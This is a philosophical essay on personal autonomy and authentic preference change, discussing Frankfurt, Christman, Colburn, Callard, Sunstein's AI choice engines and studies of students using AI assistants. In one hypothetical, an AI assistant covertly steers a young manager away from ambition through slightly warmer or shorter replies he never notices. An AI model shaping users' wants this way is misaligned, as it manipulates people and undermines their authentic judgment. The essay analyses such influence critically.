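In *Liberal Pluralism*, Galston required that people have a real chance to leave their communities. They must know about alternatives and be able to assess them, must not have been brainwashed, and must be fit to take part in some other way of life. These conditions come close to requiring the ability to revise one's ends. To enforce them, a state would have to inspect the schooling of closed communities, as a state that promoted autonomy would. Galston can reply that he wants people only to be able to examine their lives if they choose, and does not want schools to encourage them to do so. That difference is real, but it is smaller than the one between his two kinds of liberalism.

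Leaving can also mean losing too much. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada held that men expelled from a Hutterite colony in Manitoba for joining another church had no right to a share of its property, which Hutterites own in common. Kymlicka has used the case to argue that people are not really free to question their religion if they must lose everything when they do. The colony could answer that no one can live a life of common ownership if any member can withdraw a share of the property on leaving. Protecting the ability to revise may therefore make it harder for others to go on living as they do.

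Sandel's argument also raises the question of whether people can revise an end that they cannot imagine being without. Suppose that Frieda Yoder, as a grown woman, could not imagine losing her faith. She might not have known any other way of life well enough to picture it. Or she might have often visited friends who had left, and still found that she could not recognise herself in any life without the church. Education can reduce ignorance of other ways of life, but it would probably not change her inability to see herself in one, and it isn't obvious that it should try.

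Rawls accepted that people can be attached in this way. In *Justice as Fairness: Political not Metaphysical* (1985), he wrote that citizens may find it unthinkable to view themselves apart from certain convictions and loyalties, but he denied that their rights depend on these attachments. His example is Saul of Tarsus, who was still the same person in law after he became the apostle Paul. Saul could hardly have imagined the change beforehand, so people can evidently lose an end they could not imagine being without. But in the biblical account his conversion was sudden and did not come from questioning his beliefs. The example is a good reason to let people keep their rights when they change, but it gives little support to the idea that everyone can question all their convictions.

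Kymlicka answers that people can question one of their ends without stepping outside all of them. They can examine it by the standards of the others, and no end is permanently exempt from this. An Amish woman who could not imagine doubting God might still come to think, because of her faith, that her church had treated her sister without mercy. Years later, she might understand the faith itself differently. Sandel could accept this kind of revision, because he allowed that people reflect on their attachments and come to understand them better. The remaining dispute is whether such reflection could lead her to give up her faith altogether. Some people do give up a faith that once seemed part of them, but they often describe it as losing part of themselves. Those who value the ability to revise have no reason to deny that this is a loss, even if the faith was a mistake.

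### If people's ends changed less, or more

If an outside influence, such as a new kind of school or an AI system consulted daily, led people to change their vocations, faiths and friendships less often, Rawls, Buchanan and Kymlicka would not count this as a loss in itself. They would count it as a loss if people had stopped hearing about other ways of life, or if something reassured them whenever they had doubts, because they would then be less likely to discover their mistakes. On this view, a lawyer whose AI assistant always talks her out of leaving has lost something, even if her career is identical to that of a contented lawyer who stays for good reasons.

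These philosophers would not count it as a gain in itself if AI's influence made people change their ends more often. The influence would help people who had been wrong and now had better reasons. It would harm people it led from worthwhile ends to worse ones, and people who took up new ends they could no longer question. Kymlicka's requirement that people endorse their own lives would not by itself reveal the harm, since an influence that changes someone's values can also lead her to endorse the result.

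Galston would not be troubled if people changed less, unless they wanted to leave their communities and could not. He would have more to regret if they changed more often, particularly if AI's influence drew them all towards the same kind of life, because there could then be fewer communities to belong to, even if everyone had left willingly. But he would have little reason to complain if people were moving between communities that remained strong and different from one another.

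Sandel would not regard an attachment as a loss merely because a person had never chosen it, so he could welcome some of the stability. But he thought people need to understand the attachments that make them who they are, and an influence that kept them loyal by giving them a false picture of their past would weaken that understanding. If more people gave up such attachments, he would count it as a loss even for those who were happy afterwards and did not miss them. Kymlicka would first ask whether the attachments had been worth keeping.

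## When a change in what someone wants is their own

If a woman's endorsement of her life can itself result from an influence, we need some other way to tell whether a change in her wants is her own. Asking whether other people had a part in it doesn't help, because parents, teachers, friends and books influence nearly everything people want. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if autonomy required people to be the ultimate source of their desires, nobody would have it. For Raz, autonomy requires independence from coercion and manipulation, but we still have to say which influences are manipulative.

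Philosophers judge in different ways whether a change in what someone wants is her own. Some ask what she thinks of the new want, or of how she came to have it. Others ask whether its cause had to stay hidden from her, whether she used her own judgment, or whether she worked to acquire it.

### Wanting to want it

In a 1971 article, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A man may want a cigarette and also wish that he didn't. Frankfurt called the want for the cigarette a first-order desire. If the man wants a particular first-order desire to move him to act, he has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

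Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and takes the drug against his will. The other is glad to have it and would try to bring it back if it faded. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict had made the craving his own, although neither addict could resist it. Other philosophers built on this idea to develop a test of autonomy, under which a want is a person's own if, on reflection, she wants it to move her. The lawyer who becomes a nurse passes this test if she is glad to care more about patients than about winning arguments, however that change came about.

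*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her that wives should obey their husbands. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she just as strongly wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. By the test, her wish to obey is her own and her reluctance to wash the dishes is not. Friedman thought the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and tried to change her wish to obey.

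A want does not become more authentic by being about other wants. If we ask whether the wife endorses her wish to obey, we will have to ask the same about that endorsement, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a person can stop the series by making a decisive commitment. He later appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness or resistance about what moves her. But if her upbringing was thorough, the wife may feel no restlessness.

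It is also unclear what endorsing a want involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people identify with a desire merely by admitting that they have it, an addict identifies with a craving he hates. If they have to approve of it, they don't identify with any trait they aren't proud of. A man may dislike his vanity even though no one else is responsible for it.

### Accepting how the want arose

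John Christman, another American philosopher, thought that whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends on the desire's history. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes the conditions Christman proposed two years earlier. The person must not have resisted the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or must be someone who would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must also not be due to anything that inhibits reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and involve no self-deception.

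The writer C. S. Lewis is a good counterexample to Christman's conditions. They imply that his faith was not his own, because he knowingly resisted it at every step. In *Surprised by Joy* (1955), he described fending off belief in God for as long as he could, and called himself "the most dejected and reluctant convert in all England" on the night he gave in. Yet he had thought about it for years, and he lived by it for the rest of his life. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman instead requires that the person would not feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on it critically, and Lewis easily meets that condition.

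Unfortunately, Friedman's obedient wife may also pass Christman's test, since people who have fully absorbed an upbringing tend to approve of it. Christman can reply that her upbringing inhibited her reflection. That is plausible, but a convent school and a music conservatory both discourage some questions, and to apply the reply more widely we would need to know which influences inhibit reflection. This is much of what we wanted to learn from the test.

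Mele noticed another gap in Christman's 1991 conditions. They concern only how the person reflected on the development of the desire, so they don't require her to be rational now. A man might have thought clearly about gambling when he took it up at twenty but be unable to do so at forty. Christman told Mele in a letter that he also wanted to require present rationality.

### Causes that have to stay hidden

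In one of Aesop's fables, a fox cannot reach some grapes, decides they are sour, and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that have changed, without the person noticing, to fit what is available.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. Sen cited a 1944 Calcutta survey in which 45.5 per cent of widowers called their health ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were among the worst-fed people in the city. In an undergraduate thesis, *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, Karavolas (2017) objects that the widows were wrong about their health and had not come to prefer illness. That seems right. People who don't complain may have adapted their wants, but they may also be misinformed or see no point in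 complaining to a surveyor.

Elster thought that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, but that people can deliberately change what they want to suit their circumstances without losing autonomy. He called this character planning. An example is a runner with a ruined knee who sets out to love swimming.

Colburn agrees, but thinks Elster failed to explain the difference. Elster wrote that adaptation is a purely causal process, but the runner's love of swimming presumably has causes too. He also wrote that it happens behind the person's back, but so does getting hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. And because Elster defined autonomous desires as those left after removing the badly formed ones, he could not use autonomy to explain what was bad about the badly formed ones.

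Colburn starts from a definition close to Raz's idea of part authorship. Autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision. They need not do this consciously. A talented pianist who becomes a cancer researcher may never have compared the two careers, but the decision is hers if she would call the research valuable on reflection, unless it results from covert influence. Colburn defines this as an influence that explains someone's commitment only as long as it stays hidden from her.

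In an example that Colburn borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and in the interval the audience wants ice cream. People suppose they want it because it is delicious. If someone tells them about the advertisements, they may decide that it is delicious anyway and want it for that reason, or they may come to see the want as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the advertisements no longer explain a sincere preference. Likewise, the fox could not go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them.

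Colburn's definition is strict, because it covers only influences that must be hidden to work, not those that just happen to be hidden. Few real influences depend entirely on the person being unaware of them, so it is reasonable to count as covert any that depend mainly on this.

Some influences are open and still take the decision away from the person. Suppose the guards in a prison camp tell a man on his first day that he will go hungry and sleepless, and listen to lectures, until he loves the country's leader. A year later he does love him. Nobody hid anything, but the love is hardly his own. This is consistent with Colburn's view, since he says only that people need to be free of covert influence and leaves open whether they need anything more. But it shows that a want can pass his test without being the person's own.

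### Using one's own judgment

Mill's account of individuality suggests a test, though he did not offer it himself: a change in what someone wants is their own to the extent that they brought it about by using their own perception, judgment and power of choice. The prisoner's change fails this test because hunger and exhaustion mostly caused it.

A person can use all her faculties and still be under someone else's control. Suppose the lawyer spends months finding out whether nursing would suit her. She reads everything she can find, interviews nurses and compares their answers, but a hospital short of staff has chosen both the articles and the nurses. Although she judges well, she ends up wanting what the hospital meant her to want.

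The test may also exclude too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that people who act on a whim can express their deepest concerns better than those who stop to examine them. Mill's recovery began when he wept over a book, and he can't have decided to weep. He then spent years working out what the experience meant for his opinions, which fits his theory better.

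### Working towards a value one cannot yet see

The American philosopher Agnes Callard defines aspiration as the "rational process by which we work to care about" something new (quoted in Katsafanas 2019, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*). In her main example, two students take the same music appreciation class. One wants only a good grade and would be happy to get it without learning to appreciate anything. The other wants to love music. She does not love it yet and cannot say quite what she would gain by it, so she has to bribe herself with chocolate to sit through a symphony. But she would refuse any bribe that got her the grade without the love of music.

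Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asks how the second student can be responsible for what she comes to value. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson to explain the difficulty. If the new value follows from values the student already has, then she is only working out what she cared about all along, and nothing in her has really changed. If it does not follow from them, then it came to her by accident or from outside, and she did not bring it about.

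Endorsement does not solve this, because people use the values they already have to decide what to endorse. The student might conclude that she ought to love music, given everything else she cares about, and still be bored by it. Callard answers that the student takes her direction from the person she is trying to become. She looks up to that person, understands her only partly at first, and corrects herself as her understanding improves. Callard uses the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea. They can never step off it, but they might end up with an entirely different boat.

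The student also needs other people. In Callard's view, teachers help with this work but cannot do it for her, and they help partly by already loving what she is trying to love. An AI system could patiently explain a symphony to her at any hour, but whether it could love the symphony is much more doubtful.

Katsafanas accepts that people do all this but doubts that it is mysterious. He once hated running but kept at it because he liked being outdoors and clearing his head. As it became easier, he came to enjoy running itself. He thinks ordinary reasons, which changed and multiplied along the way, explain the whole process. If he is right, Callard has described a common kind of rational effort rather than a special kind of reason. This makes little difference to whether the new want is the runner's own, since he worked for it either way. Katsafanas also observes that all of Callard's aspirants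 have models to follow, and that she does not consider anyone who aspires to value something nobody else values. Mill's most original people would be in that position.

As a test of ownership, aspiration leaves out people who acquire a value without trying to. The lawyer did not look after her dying parent in order to learn to care about nursing, but it would be odd to say that her new vocation is not hers. The test may also count too many changes as a person's own. An earnest recruit to a harsh sect admires the believer he hopes to become, practises daily, and struggles against his doubts. Callard describes aspiration as learning about value, so she could answer that the recruit learns nothing if the sect's values are false. But then we could not tell whether a change was his own until we had decided whether it was good, and Raz had reason to keep the two questions apart, since even a swindler's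 life is of his own making.

### Four cases

We can compare the tests by applying them to the same cases, including the fox and the music student. In another case, someone secretly gives a drug to a man while he sleeps. He has never cared about gardens, but he wakes up longing to garden and is delighted to have this desire.

In the last case, a young manager who hopes to run his company one day talks to an AI assistant every evening. After a year he is content with his job and no longer wants promotion. This could happen in two ways. In the open version, the assistant questions early on whether promotion would make him happy, and gives reasons. He knows the conversations lean against promotion, and he often argues back. In the unnoticed version, the assistant's replies are slightly warmer when he describes a quiet weekend and slightly shorter when he mentions his career. No single reply is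 false or strange, he never sees the pattern, and perhaps nobody designed it.

| Is the new want the person's own? | He or she endorses it now | He or she accepts how it arose | No covert influence | He or she used judgment | He or she worked towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and grapes | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Music student | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Man drugged in his sleep | Yes | No | No | No | No |
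| Manager, openly | Yes | Yes | Yes | If he weighed the reasons | Only if he was trying to become content |
| Manager, unnoticed | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not | Hardly | No |

If the fox could reflect as humans do, he would be pleased not to want sour grapes, so he would pass the test of endorsement. Everyone else passes it too, including the man who was drugged, because the drug gave him both the longing and his delight in it. If it had given him only the longing, he would fail, like the unwilling addict. A person given a more thorough drug is therefore more likely to pass than one given a less thorough drug, which is a strong reason not to rely on endorsement alone.

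Christman's test is harder to apply to the fox, because a proud fox would be ashamed to learn why he had stopped wanting the grapes, while a tired one might be relieved to be rid of the longing. But his low opinion of the grapes involves self-deception, which Christman's conditions exclude. Those conditions may even exclude the music student, since Callard says that aspirants sometimes pretend, even to themselves, to enjoy an activity. I take it that the student passes because she took up the pretence as a means to something she wanted. Colburn makes a similar allowance for someone who fails to change his own character and deliberately submits to an expert in covert persuasion.

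The drug is an awkward case for Colburn because it would have worked just as well on a man who knew about it, so it didn't strictly need to be hidden. But Colburn's account of the cinema suggests how he would deal with it. The man believes that he wants to garden because gardening is worthwhile, and the drug can explain that sincere belief only while he doesn't know about it. Once he finds out, he will either look for better reasons to garden or start to see the longing as a symptom.

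The two managers end the year with the same job and the same contentment. They differ only in how they got there, so a test of the result alone cannot distinguish them. Even in the open version, the manager might not have used his judgment much. If the assistant's replies raised the subject every evening, he might have given way out of weariness, as John might in Swan's small town.

In the unnoticed version, it matters a great deal whether the influence was covert or the manager simply didn't notice it. Friends also change people gradually without their noticing, and most people would not mind being told. We can find out which it was by telling the manager about the pattern. If he says he had been coming round to the view anyway, and still holds it after a month without the assistant, the influence was probably not covert. If his old ambition returns and he is angry, it probably was. Researchers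 could run a similar test on many users by telling some of them about an influence and seeing whether it still works.

### When the standard changes too

Suppose nobody tells the manager anything, and we ask him whether the year did him good. He says it did, because he sleeps better and sees more of his friends. But he had not cared much about sleep and friends before. If the assistant had encouraged his ambition instead, he would probably now say the year did him good because he had stopped wasting his weekends.

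Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find this difficulty in a standard that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had helped to popularise. Under it, officials who steer people's choices should aim to make them better off by their own judgement. Paul and Sunstein now argue that in life-changing decisions the standard may not favour any one option, because people might be happy whatever they chose. A person who has a child and one who doesn't may each be glad of their choice, and neither is mistaken.

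The earlier person's judgment doesn't always settle the question either. A year ago the manager would have been appalled at what he was going to become, but people are often appalled by changes they have good reason to make. Callard mentions adults who are proud of their indifference to art because they think it shows they are unpretentious, and who would see a love of painting as a loss. If we always used the earlier person's standard, hardly anyone could be right to change deeply, but if we always used the later person's, hardly any successful influence could be wrong.

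Callard gives the later standard authority when the person was already trying to acquire it. The music student was, so when she finally judges by it, she is judging as she had hoped to. The manager had no picture of the contented man he was about to become and was not trying to become him. So Callard's answer gives us no reason to let the contented man decide.

In practice, people's standards seldom all change together, and this helps them judge a change more than any rule about which self to believe. The manager may have lost his ambition but kept his dislike of being handled. He can use that dislike to judge what happened to him, much as Kymlicka thought people could question one end by the standards of others. This is easier when an influence affects only part of a person's life. A drug that makes a man love gardens doesn't change his opinions on honesty, but an assistant he consults about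 work, marriage, politics and religion could shift many of his standards slightly, leaving him fewer unchanged standards to judge by.

A want can also become someone's own after she acquires it. Nobody chooses her first language or first loves, but many people later find their own reasons for keeping them. The man who learns about the drug may go on gardening for ten years and discover things in it that have nothing to do with the drug. His want to garden may then be as much his own as his neighbours' is, though it would still have been wrong to drug him.

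### Authenticity and agency

In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) distinguishes two sides of autonomy. Authenticity means that people's beliefs, values and motives are their own and do not result from manipulation or distortion. Agency means that people can act on their beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options. All five tests concern authenticity. Raz's man in the pit lacks agency even if his wish to get out is authentic.

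Prunkl introduced the distinction because official guidelines on AI all praise autonomy but disagree on what threatens it. An expert group advising the European Commission warned against unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote of the "capacity for human determination". Protecting voters from online manipulation does not give passengers more control over a driverless car.

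Under authenticity, she lists manipulation, deception and adaptive preferences. She thinks systems that select what people see online can lead them to want what the systems offer, especially since people tend to trust suggestions from computers. Under agency, she lists lost opportunities, as when a biased algorithm keeps patients from getting care; lost liberties, as under mass surveillance; paternalism; and the loss of competence in people who hand too many decisions to machines. Her examples of threats to authenticity are mainly systems that select or recommend things other people have made. An assistant also writes what the user reads and answers what he says, so it could affect his wants more, though experiments would have to show how much it does.

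Prunkl recommends Christman's later test for finding out whether an AI system undermines authenticity. She argues that watching what users do is not enough, because we need to know whether they endorse their decisions when they have a chance to reflect on them critically. This is better than counting clicks, but if a company merely asked the manager whether he was happy with his year, he would say yes. His answer wouldn't count for much unless someone had first shown him the pattern in the replies.

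Agency and authenticity also affect each other. The fox lost an option and then stopped wanting it, so a problem of agency became one of authenticity. The reverse can also happen. Someone whose assistant has made most of her decisions for years may sincerely approve of the arrangement when a researcher asks her to reflect on it, partly because she has had little practice at reflecting.

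## Why choose for oneself if an adviser knows better?

An assistant could make most of a woman's decisions for years without deceiving her, and it might explain every recommendation and usually be right. If she follows it because she has good reason to trust it, she is like a patient who listens to a good doctor, and her wants pass most tests of whether they are her own. But Mill argued that judgment, like a muscle, weakens without use, and that applies however good the advice is. The Cosmos Institute, which funds and teaches technologists interested in philosophy, built on Mill's argument in 2026 when it criticised Cass Sunstein's proposal for AI systems that help people choose.

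### The case for choice engines

In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that AI can be liberal. He starts from the liberal insistence on freedom of choice, which he traces to a commitment to personal autonomy and individual dignity. He takes Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek as its defining defenders and emphasises their arguments about knowledge. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere have to rely on general presumptions that may not fit. Hayek thought no central planner could gather what millions of people know about their particular situations.

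If people should choose for themselves mainly because they know best, an adviser that knows more than they do weakens the case for letting them choose. An AI system might track a man's spending better than he does and store his medical history more accurately than he remembers it. Sunstein proposes choice engines, AI systems that recommend options to people while leaving them free to refuse. Sunstein's *Brave New World?* (2024) describes more fully how one would work. People give some information about themselves and their preferences and receive one or more recommendations. A laptop buyer might enter a maximum price, a maximum weight and a minimum battery life. Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asked what breed to get. It listed eight, and he called the answer excellent.

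Sunstein thinks that people often choose badly by their own standards because they lack information or have behavioural biases. His main example is present bias, which means giving the future less weight than any reasonable discount would justify. He cites a study of car buyers who treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. He calls the costs that people impose on their future selves "internalities", after "externalities", the economists' term for costs imposed on others.

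Governments already try to correct such mistakes with labels, but everyone gets the same label. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels change behaviour less among people with self-control problems than among people without them. Home energy reports save households money on average, yet some households would pay not to receive them. A choice engine could help the people who need it and leave the others alone.

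Sunstein distinguishes degrees of paternalism. An engine for retirement plans might just offer a menu. It might recommend one plan, or ask "are you sure?" and require extra clicks from anyone who picks a plan with high fees. At the extreme, it might forbid every plan except the one it rates best. Sunstein wants to preserve considerable freedom of choice because people care about different things, and he thinks engines that do so can respect autonomy and still make people better off. He also says that illiberal AI already exists, and warns that companies may use these engines to exploit people's biases, that AI systems may have biases of their own, and that the law will have to guard against deception and manipulation.

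This is persuasive for laptops and refrigerators, because the buyer has already decided what she wants the machine for and the engine helps her find a suitable one. Choosing a dog is slightly different, because someone who has never lived with one may find out what he cares about in a dog only by comparing breeds. Sunstein could tell that ChatGPT's answer was good because he knows a lot about dogs, and he noted that he would have put Labradors first. Someone who had left every such choice to an engine would be less able to judge the answer.

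### Choosing as practice

In *Brave New Nudge*, Cosmos Institute grants that choice engines may do what Sunstein hopes, but thinks their greatest danger is that they work. It quotes his remark that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge while its music is romantic, and complains that he attends only to the words. The Institute takes Mill's deeper point to be that choosing makes people better choosers, and that what deciding does to a person matters more than the quality of any one decision.

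Suppose a woman asks an engine which car to buy and accepts the answer. She may get a better car than she would have found herself. But if she never weighed the options or asked herself what she wanted from a car, she got no practice at either. The Institute thinks this is trivial if it happens once. If it happens with every significant decision for ten years, she will still be free to refuse each recommendation but may no longer have the judgment that would make refusing worthwhile.

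The Institute reads Hayek in a similar way. Much of the knowledge he prized does not exist until people act, make mistakes and adjust, so a system cannot collect it in advance. Hayek also wrote that coercion eliminates a person "as a thinking and valuing" being. The Institute argues that a system that did a person's thinking and valuing for her could have the same effect without coercion. This extends Hayek's claim, which was about one person bending another to his purposes. A woman who asks for advice about cars is still pursuing her own purposes.

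The Institute distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, which is determining what to want by one's own judgment. It thinks Sunstein's standards of welfare and freedom of choice cover only agency, so he cannot see that a choice engine may increase agency while reducing autonomy. This differs from Prunkl's distinction between agency and authenticity because, for the Institute, autonomy requires people to have exercised their judgment, not just to be free of manipulation.

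It also describes how deference reinforces itself. The more an engine outperforms a person's judgment, the more reasonable it is for her to defer to it, but deferring gives her less practice at judging, which widens the gap. The habit of deferring to a good engine would then leave her vulnerable to a bad one.

The ratchet could happen, but it depends on how general judgment is. If people use a single faculty of judgment to choose both cars and vocations, a woman who stops choosing cars may become worse at choosing a vocation. But if people learn to judge cars by choosing cars, and vocations by living with them, she loses only her skill at judging cars. Mill's comparison with muscles is compatible with either view, since exercise can strengthen a person's legs and leave the arms weak.

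The Institute is not quite fair to Sunstein when it implies that he overlooked the development of judgment. The Living Library, a website about governance research, reproduces the summary of an earlier paper in which he wrote that learning, and "developing one's own preferences and values", may be a reason to make people choose actively. He treated this as one consideration to weigh against the time that decisions take and the mistakes people make, whereas the Institute sees it as a large part of why freedom matters.

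### Who sets the standard

Sunstein wants engines to steer people towards what they would choose if they were adequately informed and free of behavioural biases. The Institute asks who decides what counts as a bias. If an engine does, it is applying a standard the person didn't write, though it feels to her like getting closer to what she really wants. The Institute calls this "constitutional drift". Her preferences are her own when she first consults the engine, but each recommendation she accepts shapes the preferences she brings to it next time, until what she wants and what it recommends are the same.

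Sunstein's own discussion of impatience shows how hard it can be to identify a bias. He allows that impatience may lead someone to stop smoking, end a bad relationship or change jobs, and that people can also be too patient. Suppose the lawyer consults an engine, which calculates the income she would lose over twenty years by becoming a nurse and flags her enthusiasm as present bias. She may be neglecting her future, or she may just care less about money than the engine assumes, and we can't tell which from facts about her spending.

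Sunstein also admits that present bias is a mistake only if a person remains the same person over time. A man who regards himself next year as somebody else might not think he owes that person anything. Sunstein accepts the ordinary view that we remain the same person, which is reasonable for pensions. It is less helpful for someone deciding whether to change what she lives for. Her future self will be the same person but may care about different things, so a loss by one set of values may be a gain by the other.

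Designers also have to decide whose interests count. Sunstein suggests that a choice engine for car buyers could include the damage done by carbon emissions, at perhaps $100 a ton, and he would let buyers see the rankings with and without it. That is a good safeguard when designers know they have chosen a standard. He would also consider having AI predict how much information people would choose to receive if they were informed and unbiased, and making that the default. The engine would then use the disputed standard to decide how much to tell people about that standard.

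People can sometimes use outcomes to correct an engine. The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem takes a middle position between Sunstein and the Institute in a discussion of AI agents that buy and sell for people. People often can't say beforehand what they want, so they delegate, see what happens, revise their instructions and delegate again. On this view, delegating can be a way of finding out what one values. For example, a man who lets an assistant plan his holidays may discover after two trips that he dislikes beaches.

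But he discovers this only because he still has his own reaction to beaches. Delegation works best where the results are plain and the person's taste does not depend on the adviser, as with fuel bills or a bad back from a hotel bed. An assistant that recommends a vocation may also supply the terms in which the person later judges it. Sunstein has accepted part of this. With L. A. Paul, he argued in 2025 that in life-changing decisions people's own later judgment may not favour any one option, in which case an engine that relies on that judgment has no basis for a recommendation.

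So the Institute's objection is strongest for decisions about ends and much weaker for choosing a car. The Institute overstates its case when it claims that the engine *necessarily* defines the standard, since the laptop buyer defined her own in three lines. A friend who tells someone "you always regret staying out late" also distinguishes her real preferences from her lapses, and she can tell him he is wrong. The Institute shows how a person could lose the ability to correct an adviser, but it offers no evidence that anyone's preferences have converged with an engine's in the way it describes.

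Sarah Thomas finds a related tension in Sunstein's book *On Liberalism* (2025). In her review, *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, she points out that Sunstein praises experiments of living but also supports nudges, which assume that somebody can identify people's errors. He could rightly reply that a nudge leaves the experimenter free to go on, but Mill valued experiments partly because nobody knows beforehand what an untried life is worth. An engine therefore has no grounds for classifying such an experiment as an error until someone has made it.

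### Handing decisions over on purpose

Sunstein has defended people's right not to choose for more than a decade. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), he argued that whether people should make a decision themselves depends largely on how burdensome it is for them to decide and how harmful their mistakes would be. Most people take a long time to choose a pension fund and choose badly, so many would gladly leave the choice to an institution they trust. A nurse who does so has more time for her patients, or for considering whether she still wants to be a nurse. Delegation could therefore strengthen her judgment about which ends to pursue, by leaving her more time to use it on important decisions.

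Sunstein now calls the ability to decide when to decide "second-order agency". According to the abstract of *Second-order agency*, a seminar he gave at Oxford for the Institute for Ethics in AI, some people find making their own choices a great benefit, while others find it a great burden and delegate to a doctor, an employer or an AI system. An authority that insists they choose for themselves overrides their choice to delegate. Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism" and adds that it "might not be very nice".

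The charge of paternalism is a good objection to forcing people to choose, but the Cosmos Institute doesn't propose that. Someone can think it unwise to hand over decisions, and say so, without wanting the law to prevent it. Mill likewise thought people should be free to make foolish choices. The charge does apply to an employer who makes every worker pick a pension, or to a company that builds an assistant to withhold an answer that a competent adult has asked for.

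People have always asked doctors, brokers and priests for advice, but that doesn't show that every kind of delegation is harmless. Few people had a single adviser for medicine, money and religion, available at any hour. Advisers also used to disagree, which left people with something to decide. For example, the lawyer's priest may have told her to follow her conscience while her accountant told her to stay.

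Mill would have set a limit to second-order agency. He thought the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Relying on a choice engine is very different from slavery because the person can take her decisions back. But she can do that only if she can still make them herself and notices when she should take them back.

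The argument that delegation saves effort for important choices also depends on which choices people hand over. Choosing a pension is tedious, but deciding whether to marry or leave a profession can be agonising. If people delegate to escape a burden, they may be most tempted to hand over the agonising decisions, and some will want to be told what to live for. Sunstein reports in an abstract in The Living Library that most people he surveyed rejected "predictive shopping", in which companies use data on past purchases to choose for their customers. This suggests people don't want to hand over everything, but he did the survey more than ten years ago, before anyone could ask an AI assistant for its reasons.

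### Mathematics with and without an assistant

Whether good advice weakens judgment is partly a question of fact. The Cosmos Institute's main evidence is an experiment that Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and four colleagues ran in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper, describes the experiment in detail, and a version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

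Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic the class had already studied, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

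The researchers varied only the practice period, assigning each class to one of three conditions. Some classes had their books and notes. Others also had a plain assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor version of the same model. Its instructions included the correct solutions, the mistakes teachers expected, and a direction to give hints without giving away the answer.

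| Condition | Average practice score, out of 100 | Average exam score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain assistant | 14 higher (48 per cent) | 5 lower (17 per cent) |
| Tutor version | 36 higher (127 per cent) | No significant difference |

The Institute quotes the 48 and 17 per cent correctly but leaves out the tutor, which matters a great deal to its argument. The tutor helped students more during practice and did no measurable harm afterwards. So students do not necessarily learn less when a system helps them more, and the kind of help seems to matter more than the amount.

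Bastani and colleagues concluded that the plain assistant did harm because students had mainly used it as a crutch and skipped the work from which they would have learned. The message students sent it most often was "What is the answer?" When the researchers put that question to it ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, so they also tested whether it had taught students mistakes. If it had, students should have done worst on exam problems that resembled the ones it tended to get wrong. The researchers found little sign of this for errors of reasoning, which were by far the most common, and only weak evidence for errors of arithmetic. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so students have even less reason to check the answers.

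The students' own impressions give some support to the Institute's ratchet, since a person who can't tell that she has stopped learning is not well placed to decide when to stop delegating. Those with the plain assistant did worse on the exam but didn't think that they had done worse or learned less. Those with the tutor thought they had done better than they would have without it, but they hadn't.

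On another point, the trial is evidence against the Institute, which expects choice engines to do the most harm to people with the weakest habits of deliberation and so to concentrate self-rule among those who already have it. The researchers looked for differences between kinds of students and found little or none. The assistants narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but in the exam the gap was about as wide as usual.

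The trial is strong evidence that students learned less from a lesson, because it was large and randomised, and independent graders marked the work. But each exam came straight after the practice, so the trial doesn't show that students lost a skill they already had, which is what the Institute fears for adults. It also can't show what ten years of reliance would do, since it covered only four sessions.

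### Trainee teachers and their lessons

Planning a lesson is closer to practical judgment than solving equations, since there is seldom one right answer. *The Impact of Unscaffolded GenAI Use on Pre-Service Teachers' AI Readiness* (2026) compared trainee chemistry teachers who designed lessons with AI, without guidance on how to use it, with a group that learned in the traditional way. Assignment to the groups was not fully random. Both groups became better at designing lessons, but the group without AI ended up significantly better. Neither group improved in critical thinking, and the AI group showed no advantage there.

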